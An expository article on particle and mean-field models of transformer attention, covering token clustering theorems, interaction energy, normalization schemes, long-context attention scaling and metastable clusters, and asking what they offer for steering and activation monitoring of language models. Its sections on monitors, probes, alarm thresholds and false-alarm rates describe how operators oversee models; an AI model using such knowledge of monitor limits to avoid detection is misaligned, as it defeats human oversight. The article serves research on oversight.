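# What interacting-particle models of attention imply for steering and monitoring language models

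## Attention as a system of interacting particles

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Most are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then revises all the vectors together over many steps.

Research that began in 2019 models these revisions as the motion of particles. Each vector is a point, the points attract one another, and researchers study where they end up. Under simplifying assumptions, mathematicians have proved that the points gather into clusters and eventually merge. People who run language models need to know whether a model is about to go wrong and where to intervene if it is. The particle model could help them if it gave them something to measure or somewhere to intervene. Whether it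 does depends heavily on how much of a real transformer the simplified model keeps.

### What a transformer computes

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model gives each token a vector of d numbers, with d typically in the thousands, and adds information about its position in the text. From here on, "token" means this vector, which changes at every layer.

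A layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network (a small neural network, also called an MLP) transforms each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(X)_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

GPT-3 stacks 96 such layers. Many open models with seven or eight billion parameters have 32.

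Attention uses three matrices of learned numbers. Multiplying token i by the matrix Q gives its query, multiplying token j by K gives its key, and multiplying token j by V gives its value. The inner product of a query with a key is a similarity score. The model exponentiates the scores, divides by their sum so that the resulting weights add up to 1 (the softmax), and takes the weighted average of the values:

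$$\mathrm{Attention}(X)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_j \rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle Qx_i, Kx_k \rangle}}$$

β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every token gets the same weight, and at large β nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. In real models, β is not a separate parameter. It stands for the combined effect of the typical size of the learned Q and K and the division of the scores by the square root of a dimension.

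Real models also run several attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V. GPT-type models add a causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on later tokens. Layer normalization keeps the vectors from growing too large. Its most common form divides each vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. After the last layer, the model converts the final token into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks an entry.

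### From layers to an equation of motion

*Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to describe this computation as particles in motion. It points out that Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, also adds a correction to the old position at each time step. The paper treats attention as the force between particles and the feed-forward network as each particle's own drift. It then uses the analogy to design a layer with half a feed-forward step on either side of attention, which corresponds to a more accurate solver and gave better results on language tasks.

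Later work simplified the transformer further in order to prove theorems. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) dropped the feed-forward networks, used the same weights at every layer and let the number of layers go to infinity. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proved that tokens cluster in a system of that kind. The system had no normalization, so tokens could diverge to infinity, and most of the results are about rescaled tokens. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023), by the same four authors, restored normalization, and most of the theorems in this literature are about the model it defined.

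Its derivation starts from the layer update, which has the form

$$X_{k+1} = X_k + F_k(X_k).$$

If we treat the layer index k as time and let the steps become very small, the update becomes a differential equation, dX/dt = F_t(X), where t is depth time.

This approximation is good only if each layer changes the tokens a little, and in a real network the step size is 1. It also depends on how the corrections shrink as layers are added. According to *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), corrections scaled by 1/L in a network of L layers lead to an ordinary differential equation, while randomly initialized corrections scaled by 1/√L leave noise that never averages out. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that whether a trained network approaches a differential equation at all depends on its initialization and scaling. This is less of a problem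 for the clustering results, since Geshkovski and colleagues state that the same techniques give their results in discrete steps.

Normalization then divides each vector by its length, which puts it on the unit sphere. The learned factors would stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid, so the particle model sets them all to 1. In support, Geshkovski and colleagues report that the factors in one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, average 0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.008. This is only one model, and it is unusual because it reuses the same weights at every layer. Another common version of layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned shift. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) note that tokens still lie on a sphere if the learned factors are equal, and conjecture that they lie on a sphere-like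 surface if not.

A point on a sphere can only move along it. The equation therefore keeps just the part of the attention output that is tangent to the sphere at x, using the projection

$$P_x\, y = y - \langle x, y \rangle\, x.$$

A larger mismatch is that the sphere model corresponds to "post-LN", which normalizes each token after attention has acted. GPT and LLaMA models use "pre-LN", which gives attention normalized copies of the tokens but lets the tokens themselves grow to any length. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, recover much of the theory by following only each token's direction. Directions obey the same equation with an extra speed factor, which for pre-LN is 1 divided by the token's length, so longer tokens turn more slowly. The model normalizes once more before it predicts a word, so the output depends on the tokens' final directions.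 But because each token has its own speed factor, the tokens' paths change as well as their timing.

The last simplification is to set Q, K and V to the identity matrix, so that tokens compare themselves directly and pull on one another directly. The result is the self-attention dynamics:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left( \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j \rangle}\, x_j \right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_k \rangle}$$

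Each token moves along the sphere toward the attention-weighted average of all the tokens. The tokens attract one another because of the choice of V. If V is minus the identity, the same equation describes tokens that repel one another.

### One update with numbers

As an example, let β = 2 and place three tokens on the unit circle, which is the sphere in two dimensions, at x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and x₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The inner products of token 1 with the three tokens are 1, 0.8 and −0.6. Multiplying these by β and exponentiating gives 7.39, 4.95 and 0.30, which sum to 12.64, so the weights are 0.584, 0.392 and 0.024. The weighted average of the tokens is (0.884, 0.254). Its tangent part at x₁ is (0, 0.254), which pulls token 1 toward token 2.

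For a full layer with step size 1, add the average to x₁, which gives (1.884, 0.254), and divide by the length. Token 1 lands at (0.991, 0.134), a turn of 7.7 degrees. All three tokens update at once:

| Token | Angle before | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.584 | 0.392 | 0.024 | 7.7° |
| 2 | 36.9° | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.075 | 32.3° |
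| 3 | 126.9° | 0.035 | 0.115 | 0.850 | 122.4° |

The gap between tokens 1 and 2 shrinks from 36.9 to 24.6 degrees. Token 3 also turns toward the others, but token 2 moves away from it at about the same rate, so the gap between tokens 2 and 3 stays near 90 degrees. Tokens 1 and 2 are therefore forming a pair before token 3 has come any closer to token 2. A larger β makes this pattern stronger. At β = 10, token 1 would give token 2 about 12% of its attention weight and token 3 about a ten-millionth.

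### The cloud of tokens and its energy

The denominator Z makes the equation awkward to analyse, because it differs from token to token. Mathematicians often replace it with the number of tokens n, which gives the unnormalized dynamics:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle x_i, x_j \rangle}\, x_j \right)$$

In the example, this makes token 1 move 4.2 times as fast and token 3 move 2.9 times as fast. Geshkovski and colleagues find the two versions qualitatively very similar, though their speeds can differ a lot.

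With thousands of tokens it is easier to follow the distribution μ of tokens over the sphere than each one separately. Tokens neither appear nor vanish as they pass through the layers, so μ changes only because they move. The mean-field equation expresses this:

$$\partial_t \mu + \mathrm{div}(\mu\, v_\mu) = 0, \qquad v_\mu(x) = P_x\!\left( \frac{\int e^{\beta \langle x, y \rangle}\, y \, d\mu(y)}{\int e^{\beta \langle x, y \rangle}\, d\mu(y)} \right)$$

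For a finite set of tokens, this description restates the self-attention dynamics. It becomes an approximation in the mean-field limit, where a smooth density replaces the actual tokens, and the standard bound on the error is weak. The bound grows exponentially with depth, which is treated as time. For randomly placed tokens, the initial error shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of tokens and d is the dimension. Halving that error takes 2^(d−1) times as many tokens, or 1,024 times as many in 11 dimensions. Better bounds exist for some systems under other measures of distance.

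One quantity summarizes the whole cloud. The interaction energy is, up to a constant, the average of exp(β × inner product) over all pairs of tokens:

$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{2\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(\beta\, \langle x_i, x_j \rangle\big)$$

It is largest when all the tokens coincide. Among all distributions on the sphere, the uniform one makes it smallest. Under the self-attention dynamics it can never fall, because its rate of change is an average of squared speeds multiplied by positive weights:

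$$\frac{dE_\beta}{dt} = \int \lVert v_\mu(x) \rVert^2 \, Z_\mu(x)\, d\mu(x) \;\geq\; 0, \qquad Z_\mu(x) = \int e^{\beta \langle x, y \rangle}\, d\mu(y)$$

In the three-token example the energy rises from 0.963 to 1.037 in one update, on its way to a ceiling of 1.847. (Some papers, Karagodin and colleagues among them, put a minus sign in front, and their energy falls.)

The unnormalized dynamics are steepest ascent on this energy. Sander and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax attention is not steepest ascent on any energy under the usual distance between distributions, even with symmetric weights. Geshkovski and colleagues showed that it is steepest ascent under a different distance. Their argument requires QᵀK to be symmetric and V to equal it. Setting Q, K and V to the identity satisfies both conditions, but ordinary training enforces neither. These conditions matter because the main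 clustering theorem relies on the energy argument to show that tokens in three or more dimensions converge to a single point from almost any start. Much of the theory of metastable states, in which separate clusters last very long before they merge, also relies on it.

### What the equation leaves out

Compared with a working language model, the self-attention dynamics lack quite a lot:

- Feed-forward networks. For Lu and colleagues these were one of the two terms in the equation of motion. Geshkovski and colleagues call them critically important in applications but leave them out of their analysis.
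- Multiple heads. A real layer adds up several attention terms with different matrices, and one head may push apart tokens that another pulls together.
- The causal mask. In the idealized model every token acts on every other, and shuffling the tokens merely shuffles the result. In a GPT-type model, later tokens never act on earlier ones. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, also omits the mask, while noting that causal attention shows closely related phenomena.
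- Weights that differ by layer. The idealized law of motion stays the same at every depth. In most real models it changes at each layer.
- Training. Identity matrices contain nothing learned from text. Training adjusts the matrices until the final vectors predict the next token, and a model whose tokens had all merged would make the same prediction at every position.

Real models also have only a few dozen layers, while many of the theorems describe what happens as depth t goes to infinity.

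### Depth time and generation time

Suppose a 32-layer model is answering a 20-token prompt. At the 200th token of its answer, it begins repeating one sentence and continues until it reaches its token limit.

The model chooses that 200th token by processing the 20 prompt tokens and the 199 it has already written through layers 1 to 32, which is one run of depth time. It then appends the new token, which advances generation time by one step, and starts again at layer 1 with 220 tokens. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues compare this cycle to a feedback loop. With a causal mask, the old tokens follow the same paths as before, so each step adds only one new path. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* adds training time as a third kind of time, but the weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed while it writes.

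Nearly all the clustering theorems concern a single run of depth time with a fixed set of tokens, but the loop in the example starts between runs. At each tick the model reduces its final vector to one word, usually with some randomness, and the theorems do not cover that step. Tokens might cluster just as strongly at layer 32 in healthy answers as in looping ones. A result about depth could still be useful if some depth quantity, such as the energy at layer 20, drifted from one tick to the next before the loop began, but this would have to be measured.

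Many other failures develop over generation time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, list responses that turn harmful partway through and responses that begin to make unsupported claims. They call the first token of the failure its onset, which is token 200 in the example.

### Steering and monitoring

Steering means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs. In the additive form, as Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write it, the vector h at layer ℓ and generation position t becomes

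$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. Engineers usually compute v from vectors recorded on example texts, for instance as the average difference between texts with and without some behaviour.

In the particle picture, adding a steering vector to a token's activation h pushes one particle. If h has length 1 and v is a unit vector at right angles to it, adding v with strength 0.5 turns the token by about 27 degrees. In a pre-LN model where h has length 10, the same push turns it by less than 3 degrees, so the effect of a given strength depends on the length of h.

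A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them. It computes a score at each token and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. The scorer is often a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates of one internal vector, which takes very little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token during generation and reduces output speed by 0.6% in one test setup, where the probe runs on an additional GPU.

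### What would count as useful

An invariant is a quantity or region that the dynamics provably preserve, or a quantity that they can change in only one direction. The interaction energy is an invariant in the idealized model. To be useful to an operator, an invariant would have to hold for the model's trained weights, be computable while the model runs, and distinguish good behaviour from bad. Even in theory, a rise in energy can't make that distinction because the energy rises for every prompt, though its level or rate of increase might.

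Control engineers instead impose invariants on a system. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a learned classifier to mark out a safe region of internal states and corrects the state as generation approaches the boundary. The guarantee comes from the controller and doesn't depend on how attention behaves on its own. Such guarantees have conditions. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) requires checking its central assumption on the particular trained model before anyone relies on the guarantee, which covers only the region where that assumption holds. Anyone who offers a clustering theorem as a safety guarantee should likewise check its assumptions on the trained model.

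An early-warning signal has to raise its alarm before the onset of the failure, and do so more often than random alarms would at the same false-alarm rate. The threshold has to be fixed in advance, and the false-alarm rate has to be acceptable to the operator. The usual metric, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor scores a random failing response above a random healthy one, so it doesn't measure timing. In De Negri and colleagues' experiments on repetition loops, a rule that checked only whether a response had hit the length limit scored almost perfectly, though it could never raise an alarm before the loop was over.

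False alarms also add up over a task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless task with ten independent readings has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the rate to 5% per task takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. A signal from inside the model should also outperform one computed from the visible text, since otherwise there is little reason to use it.

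An intervention point is a layer and a position where a specified push changes the later output in the intended way and leaves the text readable. Ye and colleagues count a steered answer as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and has not collapsed into repetition or malformed text. The particle theory deserves credit only if it also predicts the location beforehand and a push there works better than an equally large push elsewhere.

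Being able to read a behaviour from a vector doesn't mean the vector will steer that behaviour well. When Ye and colleagues built steering directions from finished answers that plainly showed the target behaviour, steering succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt succeeded 48% of the time.

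## Theorems on long-run clustering and its speed

The self-attention dynamics nearly always end the same way. In three or more dimensions, at any β of at least 0 and with any number of tokens, almost every start leads to a single cluster:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \lVert x_i(t) - x_j(t) \rVert = 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions, but they have zero volume, so a randomly drawn starting point avoids them with probability 1. The theorem covers both the normalized and the unnormalized equation. It gives no bound on how long the merger takes.

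Markdahl and colleagues proved a more general version in 2018, while studying how groups of agents can reach consensus. Geshkovski and colleagues did not know of this result when they first posted their paper, which then covered only small β (below roughly 1/n for n tokens) and large β (above roughly n²). Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues connected the two lines of work and gave a short proof in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (2024).

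### Why the tokens merge

The proof uses the interaction energy instead of following the tokens' paths. This energy rises until the tokens stop moving. Rising energy alone would not keep the tokens from drifting forever, but a classical theorem of Łojasiewicz shows that, for a function this smooth, every path converges to a rest point.

Many rest points are not single clusters. Two tokens at opposite poles stay put, because each pulls the other straight through the sphere and the pull has no tangent part. The proof shows that every such arrangement is a saddle, meaning that some small movement away from it raises the energy. To find that movement, pull all the tokens toward a common direction w. On average over all choices of w, the second derivative of the energy along the movement is at least

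$$\frac{1}{n^2 d} \sum_{i,j=1}^{n} e^{\beta c_{ij}}\,(1 - c_{ij})(d - 2 - c_{ij}), \qquad c_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j \rangle.$$

Every inner product is at most 1, so when d ≥ 3 every term is nonnegative, and a term is zero only when its two tokens coincide. The average is therefore positive unless all the tokens have merged, and when it is positive, at least one direction leads uphill.

The last step applies the center-stable manifold theorem, which implies that the set of starting configurations that end at a saddle has zero volume. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe one such configuration in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*. It places 2% of the tokens at the top of a circle and the rest in two equal groups on either side of the bottom. The lower groups merge, while the top group never moves because the pulls from left and right cancel. Any slight shift to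 one side would break this balance.

The same argument covers both versions of the equation, because dividing by Z changes how fast each token moves but not the rest points or which directions lead uphill from them.

On a circle the factor d − 2 − c becomes −c, which is negative for tokens less than 90 degrees apart, and the averaging argument fails. Criscitiello and colleagues even constructed another attraction rule, increasing and convex like the exponential, under which five or more tokens on a circle can get stuck apart. For the exponential rule itself, Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, proved that tokens merge from almost every start whenever β is at least −0.16. (A negative β makes each token attend most to the tokens least like it. Below −2/3, merging can fail.)

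For language models, which have thousands of dimensions, the assumption about the weights matters far more than the restriction to the circle. The energy argument requires V to equal a symmetric QᵀK, and training does not enforce that. In *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which V was not the identity. The tokens first gathered along directions set by Q, K and V together, and later moved to directions set by V alone. The paper proves the first stage for large β, up to depth times of order log β, and conjectures the second. Since real models have few layers, the first stage is probably more relevant to them.

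### Tokens that share a hemisphere

The single-cluster theorem gives no speed. Geshkovski and colleagues proved an exponential rate for tokens that all start in one open hemisphere, which means that some direction w has a positive inner product with every token. Such tokens approach a common point x* with

$$\lVert x_i(t) - x^* \rVert \leq C e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The tokens also never leave the hemisphere, because no layer can reduce their smallest inner product with w. Let m be this smallest inner product before a given layer. Attention adds to each token a weighted average of the tokens, and both the token and the average have an inner product of at least m with w, so their sum has at least 2m. The sum has length at most 2, so after normalization the inner product is still at least m.

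This argument requires only that the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and that V is the identity. Q and K can be any matrices and can change from layer to layer. These conditions are much weaker than those the energy argument requires.

The proof guarantees only slow convergence. Once every token is within 60 degrees of the limit x*, the largest gap (1 minus the cosine between a token and x*) shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(2n e^(2β)). With 32 tokens and β = 1, that is 0.002 per unit of depth time, so the gap could take up to about 330 units to halve. Actual rates can be far higher, as the equiangular model below shows.

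Independent, uniformly random tokens share a hemisphere with probability 1 whenever the dimension d is at least the number of tokens n. Older models satisfied this condition comfortably. GPT-3 has 12,288 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens, and Geshkovski and colleagues give 4,096 dimensions and sequences of 512 or 1,024 tokens for ALBERT XLarge v2. Llama 3.1 8B does not satisfy it at full context, because it has 4,096 dimensions and accepts about 128,000 tokens. Many current models accept more.

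A formula due to Wendel gives the probability when there are more tokens than dimensions:

$$p = 2^{-(n-1)} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 98% at 8,000 tokens, exactly one half at 8,192, about 0.04% at 8,500, and effectively zero at 128,000. So the condition almost certainly holds for a short chat and almost certainly fails for a long document.

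Real tokens are not uniformly random, though. If they all have a positive component along some common direction w, they share a hemisphere however many there are. Testing this on the recorded vectors is better than inferring it from d and n. Linear programming can determine whether such a w exists, and the average token is an easy first guess.

### A rate for very many tokens

Chen and colleagues removed the hemisphere condition for the unnormalized dynamics in the mean-field limit. They require a square-integrable starting density whose average vector is not zero. If β is below a threshold β₀, the density converges to a single point, and its root-mean-square distance from that point satisfies

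$$W_2(\mu_t, \delta_{x_\infty}) \leq C_0\, e^{-t/100} \quad \text{for } t > T_0.$$

The constants β₀, C₀ and T₀ depend on the starting density, so the theorem does not predict when a particular prompt will collapse. Even after T₀, the guaranteed bound on the distance takes about 69 units of depth time to halve, which is more layers than many models have.

Some limit on β is necessary. Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 100 in which a third of the density lies in a tiny interval on a circle and the rest lies in a tiny interval on the opposite side. Each group contracts to its own point, and the two never merge. The example is consistent with the theorem for finitely many tokens, because a random sample from the same density would almost surely lack the exact symmetry that keeps the groups apart. It shows that a result about finitely many tokens need not hold for infinitely many.

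### Exact speeds when all angles are equal

Sharper predictions come from the equiangular model, in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine ρ. The symmetry of the equation keeps the cosines equal, so one number describes the whole system:

$$\dot{\rho} = \frac{2 e^{\beta\rho}\,(1-\rho)\,\big((n-1)\rho + 1\big)}{e^{\beta} + (n-1)\,e^{\beta\rho}}$$

Suppose the tokens start at right angles, so that ρ = 0. Each token gives every other token an attention weight of 1/(e^β + n − 1). Both members of a pair move, which doubles the effect, so the starting slope is 2/(e^β + n − 1). Integrating the equation for 32 tokens gives the full time to collapse:

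| β | Starting slope | Depth time until the cosine reaches 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 179 |

If one layer counts as one unit of depth time, a 32-layer model collapses in its early layers at β = 1. At β = 9, the cosine has reached only about 0.009 by the last layer. Most of the delay appears once e^β is much larger than the number of tokens, because each token then attends almost entirely to itself.

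Late in the process, when ρ is near 1, the gap 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) under the normalized equation, whatever the value of β. Under the unnormalized equation the decay rate is 2e^β instead of 2, so the gap closes much faster when β is large.

Random vectors in high dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so this start is less artificial than it looks. Geshkovski and colleagues simulated 32 random tokens from 1,024 starts at each setting. In 1,024 dimensions, the boundary between merged and unmerged runs followed the equiangular curve closely. In 8 dimensions, the boundary was blurred because tokens often paused in several clusters, which the equiangular model cannot represent.

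The support here comes from the simulations. A theorem also compares random tokens with the curve, but the comparison holds with probability at least 1 − 2n²d^(−1/64). For n = 32 tokens, this bound is positive only when the dimension d exceeds 2⁷⁰⁴.

### Where normalization goes

All of these speeds assume post-LN, while most current language models use pre-LN. Karagodin and colleagues solved the equiangular model for both. As tokens line up, attention adds nearly a unit vector in the same direction at every step, so under pre-LN a token's length grows in proportion to t. This slows its turning, and the gap obeys

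$$\dot{\varepsilon} \approx -\frac{2\varepsilon}{t}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - \rho,$$

which gives a gap of order 1/t² instead of e^(−2t). Between t = 16 and t = 32, that is a fourfold reduction under pre-LN and a reduction by a factor of about 8 × 10¹³ under post-LN.

Other schemes change the start as well as the end. Peri-LN, which the developers of Gemma 3 reportedly use, normalizes both the input and the output of attention. The nGPT design keeps tokens on the sphere, normalizes the attention output and learns a step size. Square-root scaling divides the update at depth t by √(t+1). With 32 orthogonal tokens of length 1 at β = 1, the formulas give:

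| Scheme | Starting slope | Late gap shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 0.059 | e^(−2t) |
| Pre-LN | 0.059 | 1/t² |
| Peri-LN | 0.323 | 1/t² |
| nGPT, step size fixed at 1 | 0.323 | e^(−2t) |
| Square-root scaling | 0.059 | e^(−4√t) |

Karagodin and colleagues favour Peri-LN because it moves tokens substantially in early layers and avoids rapid collapse in late ones. In their simulations of single-head attention with random weights in 512 dimensions, tokens collapsed faster under post-LN and nGPT than under pre-LN and Peri-LN, as the formulas predict.

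That is some evidence for the ordering, but not for the exact rates. In transformers with random weights, token lengths grow like √t rather than t, so they slow the turning less. Karagodin and colleagues list this mismatch among the limits of their analysis. Slower turning also has a drawback, because late layers of pre-LN models change the tokens so little that engineers can remove some of those layers with minimal loss.

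The single-cluster theorem is also weaker with pre-LN or Peri-LN, because its proof does not rule out that some token's length stops growing and the tokens never merge. Karagodin and colleagues rule this out when the number of tokens n is less than e^β, which for 128,000 tokens means a β above 11.8.

### Long contexts

More tokens can speed up collapse once the tokens point in partly similar directions. In the equiangular model with β = 9, when the cosine between tokens is ρ = 0.5, it rises at 0.14 per unit of depth time with 32 tokens and at 0.46 with 1,000. With 1,000 tokens, the small weights each token gives to the others add up to more than the weight it gives itself.

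To keep attention selective, β has to grow with the context. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, a paper by the same four authors as the mean-field result, set β = γ log n and looked for the critical γ. Before normalization, a token's weight on itself is e^β = n^γ. Its n − 1 weights on the others add up to about n^(1+γρ). The two are equal when

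$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

At a cosine of ρ = 0.5, the critical γ is 2. When γ is below 2, the weight a token gives itself becomes negligible as n grows, so every token receives nearly the same average and a single attention layer without a residual connection sends all cosines to 1. When γ is above 2, each token attends only to itself and the cosine stays at 0.5. At γ = 2, each output is half the token itself and half the common average. Each output then has squared length (1 + 3ρ)/4 = 0.625, and two outputs have inner product 0.5, so their cosine is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

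A residual connection softens the jump. The formula that Chen and colleagues derive for this case gives the following output cosines in the limit of many tokens:

| γ | No residual connection | Residual, tokens of length 1 | Residual, tokens of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Exactly 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Above 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The transition is also gradual at realistic lengths. With 1,000 tokens and no residual connection, the output cosine is about 0.98 at γ = 1.5 and 0.58 at γ = 2.5.

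A layer that raises the cosine also raises the critical value of γ for the next layer. At a cosine of 0.8 the critical value is 5, so a γ of 2 that exactly equaled the critical value at an earlier layer is now far below it. In this model, therefore, one fixed γ cannot stay at the critical value throughout a deep stack.

The transition also matters for steering. Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly small changes in the input tokens affect the attention output. In the equal-angle case, the average sensitivity tends to zero below the critical γ. For unit-length tokens in high dimensions, its mean square is about 1/4 at the threshold and about 1 above it. Below the threshold, the effect of a small steering change would mostly have to pass through the residual connection.

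Equal angles are a strong assumption that requires at least n dimensions. Chen and colleagues assumed only that the cosines lie between two positive bounds, ρ₁ and ρ₂, which is possible with far fewer dimensions than tokens. The smallest cosine then rises if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁), and angles stay the same if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). With cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, those limits are 1.25 and 5. When γ is between the limits, and under further assumptions, each token can concentrate on a small set of similar tokens, which is arguably the purpose of attention.

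Scaling rules used in practice broadly match the logarithmic law. Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT multiply attention scores by a factor proportional to log n, and YaRN uses (log n)². Other assumptions about the tokens lead to other laws. If the scores are random Gaussian numbers, the critical β grows like √(log n). *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) treats random tokens in a fixed dimension d and finds a critical β of order n^(2/(d−1)). In that setting, a query effectively attends to tokens within a distance of about 1/√β. Adding tokens brings closer neighbours, so β has to grow at this rate to keep the number of tokens within that distance constant.

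The disagreement stems from how close a token's nearest competitors are. The logarithm applies if the best match stays ahead of the rest by a fixed margin as the context grows. Whether this holds in a trained model has to be measured.

### Candidates for an invariant or a control

The most obvious candidate for an invariant is that the energy rises. The energy can be estimated from a sample of token pairs, which avoids computing all of the roughly 8 billion pairs in a context of 128,000 tokens. But it is guaranteed to rise only with the special weights, and measurements show that it does not always rise in trained models. The length of the average token vector is a simpler statistic. In the idealized model it never falls at β = 0, but Chen and colleagues show that it can fall when β is positive.

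The shared-hemisphere condition rests on weaker assumptions, since Q and K can be arbitrary. However, operators would want to keep tokens out of a shared hemisphere, because tokens inside one can only draw together in the idealized model. Proof that they will stay there is therefore proof that they will eventually collapse. The condition is also a poor warning sign for short prompts, because random tokens in high dimensions start in a shared hemisphere whether or not the answer turns out well.

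Attention scale and normalization control the speed of collapse but do not detect it. Normalization is part of the architecture a model trains with, so an operator can hardly change it later. Attention scale multiplies the attention scores and is easy to change while a model runs, although a large change may be incompatible with the trained weights.

Attention scale also gives the theory a rare link to generation time, because the context grows with every token the model writes. At fixed β, attention in the equiangular model becomes diffuse once the context passes about

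$$n^* = e^{\beta(1-\rho)}$$

tokens. With β = 14 and ρ = 0.5 that is roughly 1,100 tokens, and at β = 20 it is about 22,000. In a trained model, the natural substitute for β(1 − ρ) would be the gap between a token's highest attention score and its typical one. An operator could track that gap against log n during generation and raise the scale when the two came close. So far this is only a prediction from the formula. The experiments in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* pass synthetic Gaussian tokens through one attention layer, and they do not test whether crossing the threshold precedes any failure in the text.

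## Theorems on clusters that last long before they merge

In simulations at moderate or large β, tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then barely move for a long time before any two merge. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that this happens when the tokens start in well-separated groups. They consider long-lasting clusters desirable because these delay full collapse.

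### Why separated groups stay apart

The theorem starts with each token inside one of several small caps on the sphere. A token belongs to a cap if its inner product with the cap's centre is at least 1 − ε. Let c be the largest inner product between points in different caps, measured after doubling ε to leave room for drift. There are then two times, T₁ and T₂, with

$$T_1 \leq 2n e^{8\varepsilon\beta} + e\,n\lambda \frac{\beta^2}{\beta - 1}, \qquad T_2 \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\, e^{(1-c)\beta}.$$

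No token leaves its doubled cap before T₂. Between T₁ and T₂, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most 2e^(−λβ), where λ is a constant somewhat below 1 − c. So the groups become tight and then last for a time exponential in β.

Rigollet says the tightening time T₁ is of order β. The bound above gives that order only for very narrow caps, with ε of order 1/β or less. For wider caps the bound grows exponentially in β, though Geshkovski and colleagues think a better proof would improve it.

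The bound on T₂ comes from following the token farthest from its cap's centre. The other tokens in the cap can only pull it inward, while tokens in other caps can pull it outward with a combined attention weight of at most n e^(−(1−c)β). The token's inner product with the centre therefore falls at no more than this rate, and it has to fall by ε before the token leaves the cap.

Like the hemisphere argument, this step works for any Q and K as long as V is the identity. Therefore, if each token's total attention weight on tokens outside its group never exceeds w, no token can escape in less than ε/w units of depth time. With ε = 0.05 and w = 0.001, that is 50 units, which is more than the number of layers in most models.

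The full theorem is harder to apply, because it also requires

$$1 - c - 8\varepsilon - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon} > 0.$$

For groups centred at right angles to one another, this requires a β of about 17 with 32 tokens and about 35 with 128,000 tokens, no matter how tight the groups are.

Metastability seems to be much more common than this condition suggests. Geshkovski and colleagues illustrate their theorem with five random tokens on a circle at β = 4. The tokens form two clusters by about t = 9 and stay in them until about t = 356. Yet no arrangement of five tokens in two groups satisfies the condition at β = 4. Large sets of uniformly random points on a circle almost never satisfy it either, but they also form long-lived clusters in simulations. Geshkovski and colleagues suspect that the right condition involves the energy of the starting configuration, and leave this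 as an open problem.

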